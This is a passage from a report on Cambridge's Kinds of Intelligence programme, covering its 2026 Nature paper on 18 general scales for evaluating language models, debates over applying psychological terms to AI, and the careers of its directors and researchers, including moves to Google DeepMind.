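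The article acknowledges that labelling items takes a lot of work and that privacy sometimes prevents publication. It cites the HELM benchmark for language models, whose developers had released their results item by item, as an example of good practice. The argument reached a large audience in *Science*, but its publication there did not settle the debate. *AI Evaluation Should Require Standardized Item-Level Data Releases*, an undated position paper on Microsoft's website, makes much the same demand and offers an archive of 10 million responses to show that such releases are practical.

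### Eighteen scales for language models

In *Evaluating AI Evaluation*, Burden (2024) called the prevailing methods "fundamentally inadequate" and urged AI researchers to learn from the sciences that compare intelligence across species. The group's most ambitious attempt to do so, *General scales unlock AI evaluation with explanatory and predictive power* (Zhou, Pacchiardi and colleagues, 2026), appeared in *Nature* on 1 April 2026. It replaced the hand-built layout with 18 ready-made scales that anyone can apply to any text question.

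The scales developed from the work on skills. In 2019 Hernández-Orallo and Karina Vold listed 14 capabilities, and in 2021 Tolan and colleagues used the list to mark whether tasks at work required each one. Zhou and colleagues dropped the capabilities that do not apply to text, split some of the others, and replaced yes or no with levels from 0 to "5+". Eleven of the scales cover general capabilities such as attention, logical reasoning and understanding other minds, and five cover areas of knowledge.

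The remaining two, atypicality and volume, affect how difficult a question is without requiring more ability. An AI system may answer a question from memory because its training data included a similar one. A question made up of ten easy sums is harder to get entirely right than one sum, although it takes no more mathematical skill. The team also recorded how easy each answer is to guess.

Rating thousands of questions by hand would have been impractical, so the researchers gave the written scales to OpenAI's language model GPT-4o, which rated 16,108 questions from 63 tasks in 20 benchmarks on all 18 scales. To check these ratings, five of the authors rated a sample of 900, with three people rating each. GPT-4o's agreement with their consensus was 0.86 on an index where anything above 0.7 counts as good. The raters had a stake in the result, but ratings from a second language model, DeepSeek-V3,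 agreed with theirs almost as well.

The team then tested 15 language models from OpenAI, Meta and DeepSeek. A model's ability on a scale is the level at which it has a 50% chance of success on questions whose other demands are no higher. The results for Llama-3.1-405B illustrate the programme's distinction between performance and capability. The model has an ability of 4.3 in natural science and scored 62% on the questions used to estimate it. If the researchers had filled the set with copies of the hardest questions, the score would have dropped below 40%, but the ability would have stayed at 4.3.

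The same approach helps to explain why people disagree about whether language models can reason. One of the smaller DeepSeek models scored 90.5% on a benchmark of school mathematics and 13.3% on one of olympiad problems. Both benchmarks supposedly test mathematical reasoning, but they require very different amounts of it. The team also checked whether the 20 benchmarks measure what their designers say they do. None of them both tested the intended abilities at a good range of levels and kept other demands low.

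### How good the forecasts were

For each language model, the researchers trained a simple statistical program to predict from a question's ratings whether the model would answer it correctly. They then measured how often the program gave a higher chance of success to a question the model got right than to one it got wrong. Guessing would score 50%. The program scored about 84% on new questions from familiar tasks, 81% on new tasks and 75% on entire benchmarks it had not seen.

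The main alternative was a language model that the researchers had trained to forecast success from the text of the question. It did as well as the simple ratings-based program on familiar tasks but fell to 79% on new ones, and it dropped much further than the program did on new benchmarks. It also took about 300 hours to train on a graphics processor, while the program took about four seconds on a laptop chip once the ratings existed.

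These are good results, and the advantage on unfamiliar material matters most to someone deciding whether to use a model. But the results support the question ratings more directly than they support the ability profiles, because the forecasting program learned each model's pattern of successes itself and never used the profiles.

The scales also need extending. They cover only text, and the battery has few questions at the top level. The best of the 15 models, which are now old, already had estimated abilities above 5, beyond the range the questions covered. Today's models would probably exceed the top of several scales, so the team needs harder questions to measure them properly.

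### Who did the work, and the CAPAIBLE lab

The *Nature* paper has 26 authors, seven of whom list CFI as an affiliation: Lexin Zhou, Lorenzo Pacchiardi, Seraphina Zhang, Jonathan Prunty, Burden, Cheke and Hernández-Orallo. Zhou also lists Princeton, Microsoft Research Asia and Valencia, and Hernández-Orallo also lists Valencia. Most of the rest were at those institutions, in other Cambridge departments, or at the Educational Testing Service in the United States. Carnegie Mellon, William & Mary, KU Leuven and the Spanish National Research Council had one author each.

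Cambridge and Microsoft give different accounts of who did the work. Cambridge Judge Business School's *New study's model predicts how AI will perform on unseen tasks* (2026) says that Cambridge led the study. Microsoft's *ADeLe* credits Microsoft researchers working with Princeton and Valencia, and doesn't mention Cambridge in that sentence. Microsoft also supported the work with a grant, according to its *Predicting and explaining AI model performance*. The author list suggests a joint project in which the programme had a large share, and the public platform for the scales has the programme's name in its web address.

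Cheke and Hernández-Orallo now lead the Cognition And Predictability in AI Behaviour Laboratory for Evaluation (CAPAIBLE). The University of Cambridge's profile *Professor José Hernández-Orallo*, which cites papers from 2026, places the lab within Kinds of Intelligence. The Centre for Human-Inspired AI's *Cognitive AI* lists Animal-AI and the skills work among its projects. Neither source gives the lab's founding date.

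On his homepage, Hernández-Orallo describes two projects that extend the group's work from chatbots to agents, AI systems that carry out tasks in many steps. With Pacchiardi and Cheke, he is building a benchmark at CFI for agents that do data science. Open Philanthropy, an American grant-maker, is funding the project, which is past its halfway point. He has also begun a project called AgentGuard with Microsoft Research Asia. Agents are a natural next test for the method, since Zhou and colleagues had left out tasks with long answers or several valid ones because they are hard to grade automatically.

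Other researchers are extending the scales to cover what a system tends to do as well as what it can do. *Capabilities Ain't All You Need* (2026) uses the same question ratings in a study of these propensities.

### Do the words mean the same thing for machines?

All this work requires researchers to label demands with words such as "memory" or "reasoning", and readers may conclude that the machine remembers or reasons as they do. Two members of the programme, Shevlin and Halina, had already raised this kind of worry in *Apply rich psychological terms in AI with care* (2019). They warned about terms such as awareness, perception, agency and theory of mind, the ability to attribute beliefs and desires to others. They were not concerned about "memory", which has long had a separate technical meaning in computing, or "learning", which is broad enough for both psychology and AI. They did not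 discuss "reasoning".

Shevlin and Halina gave three reasons for care in applying psychological terms to machines. Psychologists have argued for decades over the evidence needed to apply these terms even to chimpanzees, so casual use confuses communication between psychology and AI research. Words like "agency" also carry moral weight and could lead people to draw conclusions about a machine's rights or responsibilities. Finally, familiar words may obscure something new. Machine vision, for example, can be fast and accurate yet make mistakes that no animal would, so it might deserve its own term.

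Their best example is ToMnet, a neural network that passed a false-belief test, a standard test of theory of mind. A psychologist would say it had learned to predict behaviour without attributing beliefs to anyone. The 2026 scales are open to the same objection. The researchers illustrate the fourth level of one scale, "Mind Modelling and Social Cognition", with a classic false-belief test, in which a child must work out that Sally will look for her marble where she left it.

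Voudouris describes how easily such a test can mislead. Language models correctly answered that a person who sees a closed bag of popcorn labelled "chocolate" will expect it to contain chocolate. When the experimenter made the bag transparent, the models still answered "chocolate", although the person could see the popcorn.

The evaluators reply that a scale describes what a task requires, not how a system meets the requirement. Zhou and colleagues count two capabilities as different if there are conceivable tasks that need a lot of one and little of the other. They do not assume that machines share the human arrangement of abilities. They also propose testing the labels by checking whether the ratings predict success on new tasks. Google's *Measuring progress toward AGI* likewise defines abilities by what they do, so its definition of memory as "storing and retrieving information over time"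 also applies to a hard disk.

This is a good answer for "memory" and probably for "reasoning", as long as people use the scores only to forecast performance. It is less convincing for theory of mind. The popcorn models would have looked capable until someone tested them with a transparent bag, and forecasts are least reliable on unfamiliar tests, where a shortcut is most likely to fail. A good forecast also cannot answer Shevlin and Halina's moral worry, because a system can score highly for mind modelling by doing well on a certain sort of question, whether or not it has a mind.

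### One set of scales for many kinds of mind

The programme began by rejecting a single yardstick for intelligence and has ended up with 18 universal scales. This may be a contradiction, depending on what the scales have in common. Hernández-Orallo, Loe and colleagues (2021), in *General intelligence disentangled via a generality metric for natural and artificial intelligence*, had already shown how shared measurements can reveal differences. People usually take general intelligence to mean success in a wide range of situations. No agent with limited resources can succeed in all of them, so Hernández-Orallo and colleagues define generality as success on all tasks up to some level of difficulty, and measure it separately from capability.

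Suppose, again with invented numbers, that there are equally many tasks at each of six levels of difficulty. One system solves every task up to level 3 and none above it. Another solves half the tasks at every level. They solve the same number of tasks, so they are equally capable, but the first is far more general. Cave's pocket calculator is an extreme case of low generality. Capability and generality can both be measured for a single individual without comparing it to an average human.

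Minds measured on the same 18 scales can still have different profiles, including combinations of high and low scores that no human has.

The choice of scales is harder to reconcile with the programme's premise. The researchers wanted capabilities that people can understand and that matter in ordinary human activities. They also set the levels by human success. As a rule of thumb, about a tenth as many people could answer correctly at each step up. These levels are easy to apply, but they depend on human performance, unlike the measure of difficulty in Hernández-Orallo's 2017 book. The scales would not cover an ability that an alien or a future machine had and humans lacked. Zhou and colleagues accept that they may have missed some capabilities, and they call their list a "catalogue" because they expect to add to it.

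In the *ADELE technical blog*, members of the team suggest that humans, animals and machines may share a moderate number of basic capabilities. The 2026 study could not test this because its subjects were all language models and its questions were all text, which excluded animals.

Hernández-Orallo and Cheke still reject the idea that intelligence can be ranked on a single scale. In August 2026 they, Cave and four co-authors argued in *Science* that evaluators should ask whether an AI system's strengths and weaknesses suit a particular role, according to the Centre for Human-Inspired AI's *Beyond the Turing Test* (2026). The 18 scales are well suited to this kind of evaluation, provided evaluators don't average them into one score.

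## Who led the programme, who worked there and where they went

At least four people have directed Kinds of Intelligence. Marta Halina, a philosopher, was the first, and Lucy Cheke, an experimental psychologist, took over in about 2021. Henry Shevlin, another philosopher, started in April 2023 and later began sharing the job with John Burden, a computer scientist. José Hernández-Orallo's ideas about measurement shaped much of the recent work, but he is not one of these four directors.

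### The directors

Halina was still Programme Director in a staff list that the University of Cambridge compiled in mid-2018 or later. The next dated evidence is a 2021 profile in which the OECD wrote that Cheke had "recently become director". Halina had launched a large project of her own, Major Transitions, in November 2020, at about the time she handed over the role. She stayed at the Leverhulme Centre for the Future of Intelligence, which listed her as a senior research fellow in September 2025.

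Cheke still had the title of director in the OECD's 2022 profile. Her term overlapped with RECOG-AI, the DARPA project on evaluating AI. The change of director doesn't by itself explain the turn towards evaluation, because Cheke had already helped to develop Animal-AI under Halina, and Hernández-Orallo had been working on measurement since before he joined the group.

Shevlin's latest CV lists him as "Programme Director" from April 2023 to June 2026, but CFI's September 2025 list has him and Burden as co-directors. Burden may have joined him partway through, but the date of Burden's appointment is unclear.

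Burden came from Cambridge's Centre for the Study of Existential Risk (CSER). He had studied computer science at Oxford and was finishing a doctorate at York when CSER's *Meet the Researcher* (2020) introduced him as a research associate. He was already working on how to evaluate the capability and generality of AI systems, and he continued this work for RECOG-AI. Cambridge's Centre for Human-Inspired AI (CHIA) also lists him as an affiliated fellow. CHIA's *John Burden*, which was online by February 2026, lists him as still working at CSER, but CSER's *John Burden* calls him a "Former Senior Research Associate". The CSER page is more likely to be right because it describes CSER's own staff.

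There is no clear public record of who has led the programme since June 2026. Burden is the most likely candidate, but CHIA's page doesn't confirm this, because CHIA was already calling him co-director months before Shevlin's term ended. The programme has continued. In August 2026, Cambridge Advance Online's *Dr Jonathan Prunty* still described Prunty as a research associate there, developing tests that compare AI systems with people on workplace tasks.

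The director has not always led the programme's main research. Most of Shevlin's publications since 2023 are about machine consciousness, agency and people's relationships with AI. Burden, Cheke and Hernández-Orallo co-wrote the 2026 *Nature* paper on the 18 scales, but Shevlin did not. Cheke gave up the directorship but now runs the CAPAIBLE lab with Hernández-Orallo, so she probably has at least as much influence on the evaluation work as before.

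### Hernández-Orallo's move to Cambridge

Hernández-Orallo spent the 2017–2018 academic year at CFI as a visiting fellow, on sabbatical from the Technical University of Valencia. He then became an associate fellow and kept working with the Cambridge group from Spain, according to CFI's *José Hernández-Orallo*. In 2021, the OECD's *Jose Hernandez-Orallo* described him as a professor in Valencia and a senior research fellow at CFI.

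Cambridge is now Hernández-Orallo's main affiliation. His homepage, which has news from 2026, lists him as Director of Research at CFI and Research Professor at Cambridge, on partial leave from Valencia. CHIA's *José Hernández-Orallo* confirms the CFI title. The title probably describes his rank rather than a role running the centre's research, because Cambridge has long used "Director of Research" for its most senior research grade.

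He now also advises the European Union's AI Office as a member of its scientific panel, and he reviewed parts of the 2026 *International AI Safety Report*. He co-authored a 2026 paper in *Science*, led by the AI Office, on proportionality in AI risk evaluations. Outside CFI's projects, he runs an international training programme on AI evaluation and founded a newsletter on the subject.

### The centre's place in the university

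CFI is now part of Cambridge's Institute for Technology and Humanity, together with CHIA and CSER, which helped to write the original grant proposal. The institute existed by November 2023, when Konstantinos Voudouris, one of the programme's researchers, began a job there.

Stephen Cave is still CFI's academic director, and he co-directs the Institute for Technology and Humanity with Anna Korhonen, a professor of natural language processing who also directs CHIA (the institute's *People* page lists all of these posts). Rachel Adams had joined CFI as executive director by March 2026. She is the founder and chief executive of the Global Centre on AI Governance, which works on inclusive and equitable approaches to governing AI. In the institute's announcement, *Dr Rachel Adams*, she said she wanted to help shape AI "in the public interest". Her background is in governance rather than the study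 of minds, and the announcement does not mention any plans for Kinds of Intelligence.

### The researchers

The table gives each person's latest confirmed position rather than listing arrivals and departures, because several people have two jobs and several who left kept a title at CFI. For some people, the latest confirmed position is only the CFI title.

| Name | Role in the programme | Latest confirmed position | Status | Source |
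|---|---|---|---|---|
| Henry Shevlin | Researcher from May 2017; director April 2023 to June 2026 | Philosopher, Google DeepMind, from May 2026; associate director of CFI | Two posts | Shevlin, 2026 |
| Murray Shanahan | Led Imperial's side from the start | Principal research scientist, Google DeepMind; professor at Imperial | Two posts | Imperial College London, undated |
| Ryan Burnell | Research associate, 2021–2023 | Research scientist, Google DeepMind | Left; associate fellow | Google, March 2026 |
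| Konstantinos Voudouris | Doctoral student from 2020; research assistant, then postdoc, November 2023 to July 2024 | Postdoc, Helmholtz Munich, from July 2024 | Left | Voudouris (2024), October 2024 |
| Karina Vold | Research fellow, 2017–2020 | Associate fellow of CFI | Left; associate fellow | CFI, September 2025 |
| Matthew Crosby (now McGill) | Postdoc at Imperial by December 2017 | Associate fellow of CFI | Associate fellow | CFI, September 2025 |
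| Danaja Rutar | Research associate on RECOG-AI | Associate fellow of CFI | Associate fellow | CFI, September 2025 |
| John Burden | Senior research fellow on RECOG-AI; later co-director | Co-director | In post | CHIA, by February 2026 |
| Lorenzo Pacchiardi | Working on a benchmark for data-science agents | Same project | In post | Hernández-Orallo, 2026 |

CFI's staff list is not fully reliable. In September 2025 it still listed Voudouris as a research assistant, more than a year after he had moved to Munich, and it omitted Hernández-Orallo. Ali Boyle, who organised the 2021 workshops with Shevlin, is also missing from the list, but her absence does not show when she stopped working with the programme.

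"Associate fellow" is also a loose category. Burnell has the title although he works elsewhere, and so does Cheke, who co-leads the programme's lab. The title shows that someone has kept a formal connection with CFI, but not how much work they do there.

Voudouris is the clearest example of someone the programme trained. He arrived with a degree in linguistics, and the programme's first two directors, Cheke and Halina, supervised his doctoral thesis, *From Animals to Algorithms*. One of his examiners was Nicola Clayton, whose experiments on scrub-jays had illustrated the founders' ideas. In the summer of 2023 he visited Alison Gopnik's laboratory at Berkeley, where he worked on how to test AI with methods from developmental psychology.

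He now works in Eric Schulz's group at the Helmholtz Munich research centre, where he tests language models and agents that learn by trial and error. He continued to collaborate with Cambridge after the move, as Hernández-Orallo had after his sabbatical. In October 2024, three months after he started in Munich, he was senior author of the paper that connected language models to the Animal-AI arena.

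### Short contracts

Price called CFI's projects, with their academic leaders and postdocs, the "root structure" of a new research community. The first two leaders of Kinds of Intelligence, Halina and Cheke, had academic posts elsewhere in Cambridge, in philosophy of science and psychology respectively, so they could give up the directorship without having to look for another job. Shevlin was the first director to come from CFI's own research staff.

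By contrast, CFI offered postdocs an initial three years in 2016 and two years in 2021. Vold's fellowship lasted from 2017 to 2020. Burnell was a research associate from 2021 to 2023, the same years as the DARPA grant, according to the Leverhulme Centre for the Future of Intelligence's *Ryan Burnell*. These dates are consistent with their leaving when their funding ended, although neither is on record as saying so.

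Voudouris had the shortest contracts. He was a part-time research assistant for four months while he finished his doctorate, then a full-time postdoc on Major Transitions for another four, including a two-week research visit to the Australian National University. Four months is ordinary for a student job but very short for a postdoc. Voudouris gives only the dates, but he may have taken the postdoc to fill the gap before Munich, or the money may have been running out.

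Not everyone on a fixed-term contract had to leave. Shevlin joined as a researcher in 2017, became a senior researcher in January 2021, and is still at CFI. He also took on a lot of teaching, co-founded CFI's two master's programmes in AI ethics, and has been its associate director for education since May 2023. He has served on hiring committees for ten teaching staff, four of them at the level of University Teaching Officer, Cambridge's term for its established academic staff. Teaching seems to have let CFI create longer-lasting jobs than research grants could, though researchers who wanted one would have to teach.

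### Google DeepMind

Three people from the programme have posts at Google DeepMind, an industry partner from the start. Shanahan joined the company in 2017, a year after CFI opened, but kept his chair at Imperial and stayed with the programme. CFI still listed him as co-lead of the Imperial Spoke in September 2025.

Shevlin's appointment attracted more attention. In April 2026 the student newspaper Varsity reported, in *Google DeepMind hires Cambridge academic for new ‘Philosopher’ role*, that he would work on machine consciousness, human-AI relationships and preparing for AGI, while continuing his teaching and research at CFI part-time. Google had supported his work before, with a $50,000 gift in 2022 for research on language models, empathy and mentalising (understanding what others think and feel).

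According to his CV, Shevlin was briefly both a Google DeepMind employee and a director of the programme, in May and June 2026. The programme's researchers test AI models, including Google's, though Shevlin was not an author of the 2024 study that tested Gemini in the Animal-AI arena. He remains an associate director of CFI, so the centre still has a senior member who works for a company it studies. Since 2017, Shanahan has also worked for Google DeepMind while holding a senior role at the centre.

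Burnell left Cambridge for the Alan Turing Institute in London, where he was a senior research associate, and was at DeepMind by March 2026. He has stayed closest to his earlier work. With Oran Kelly, a product manager, he announced a framework for measuring progress towards AGI that divides intelligence into ten abilities, including attention, reasoning and social cognition.

Google also offered $200,000 in prizes to outside researchers who could design tests for the five abilities where it thought existing evaluations were weakest. The prizes show that it was short of good cognitive tests and willing to pay for them. They are better evidence of demand for this work than the three appointments, of which only Burnell's suggests that the company wanted people who could do what RECOG-AI did. Shevlin's job is mainly philosophical, and Shanahan's predates nearly all of the programme's work on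 evaluation.

The framework measures AI systems against humans, although the programme had objected early on to putting humans at the centre. Burnell and Kelly propose giving the same tasks to a representative sample of adults, then placing each AI system within the range of human results. A range is more informative than a single "human level" because people differ. The 18 scales that Burnell's former colleagues published two weeks later also use humans as the standard.
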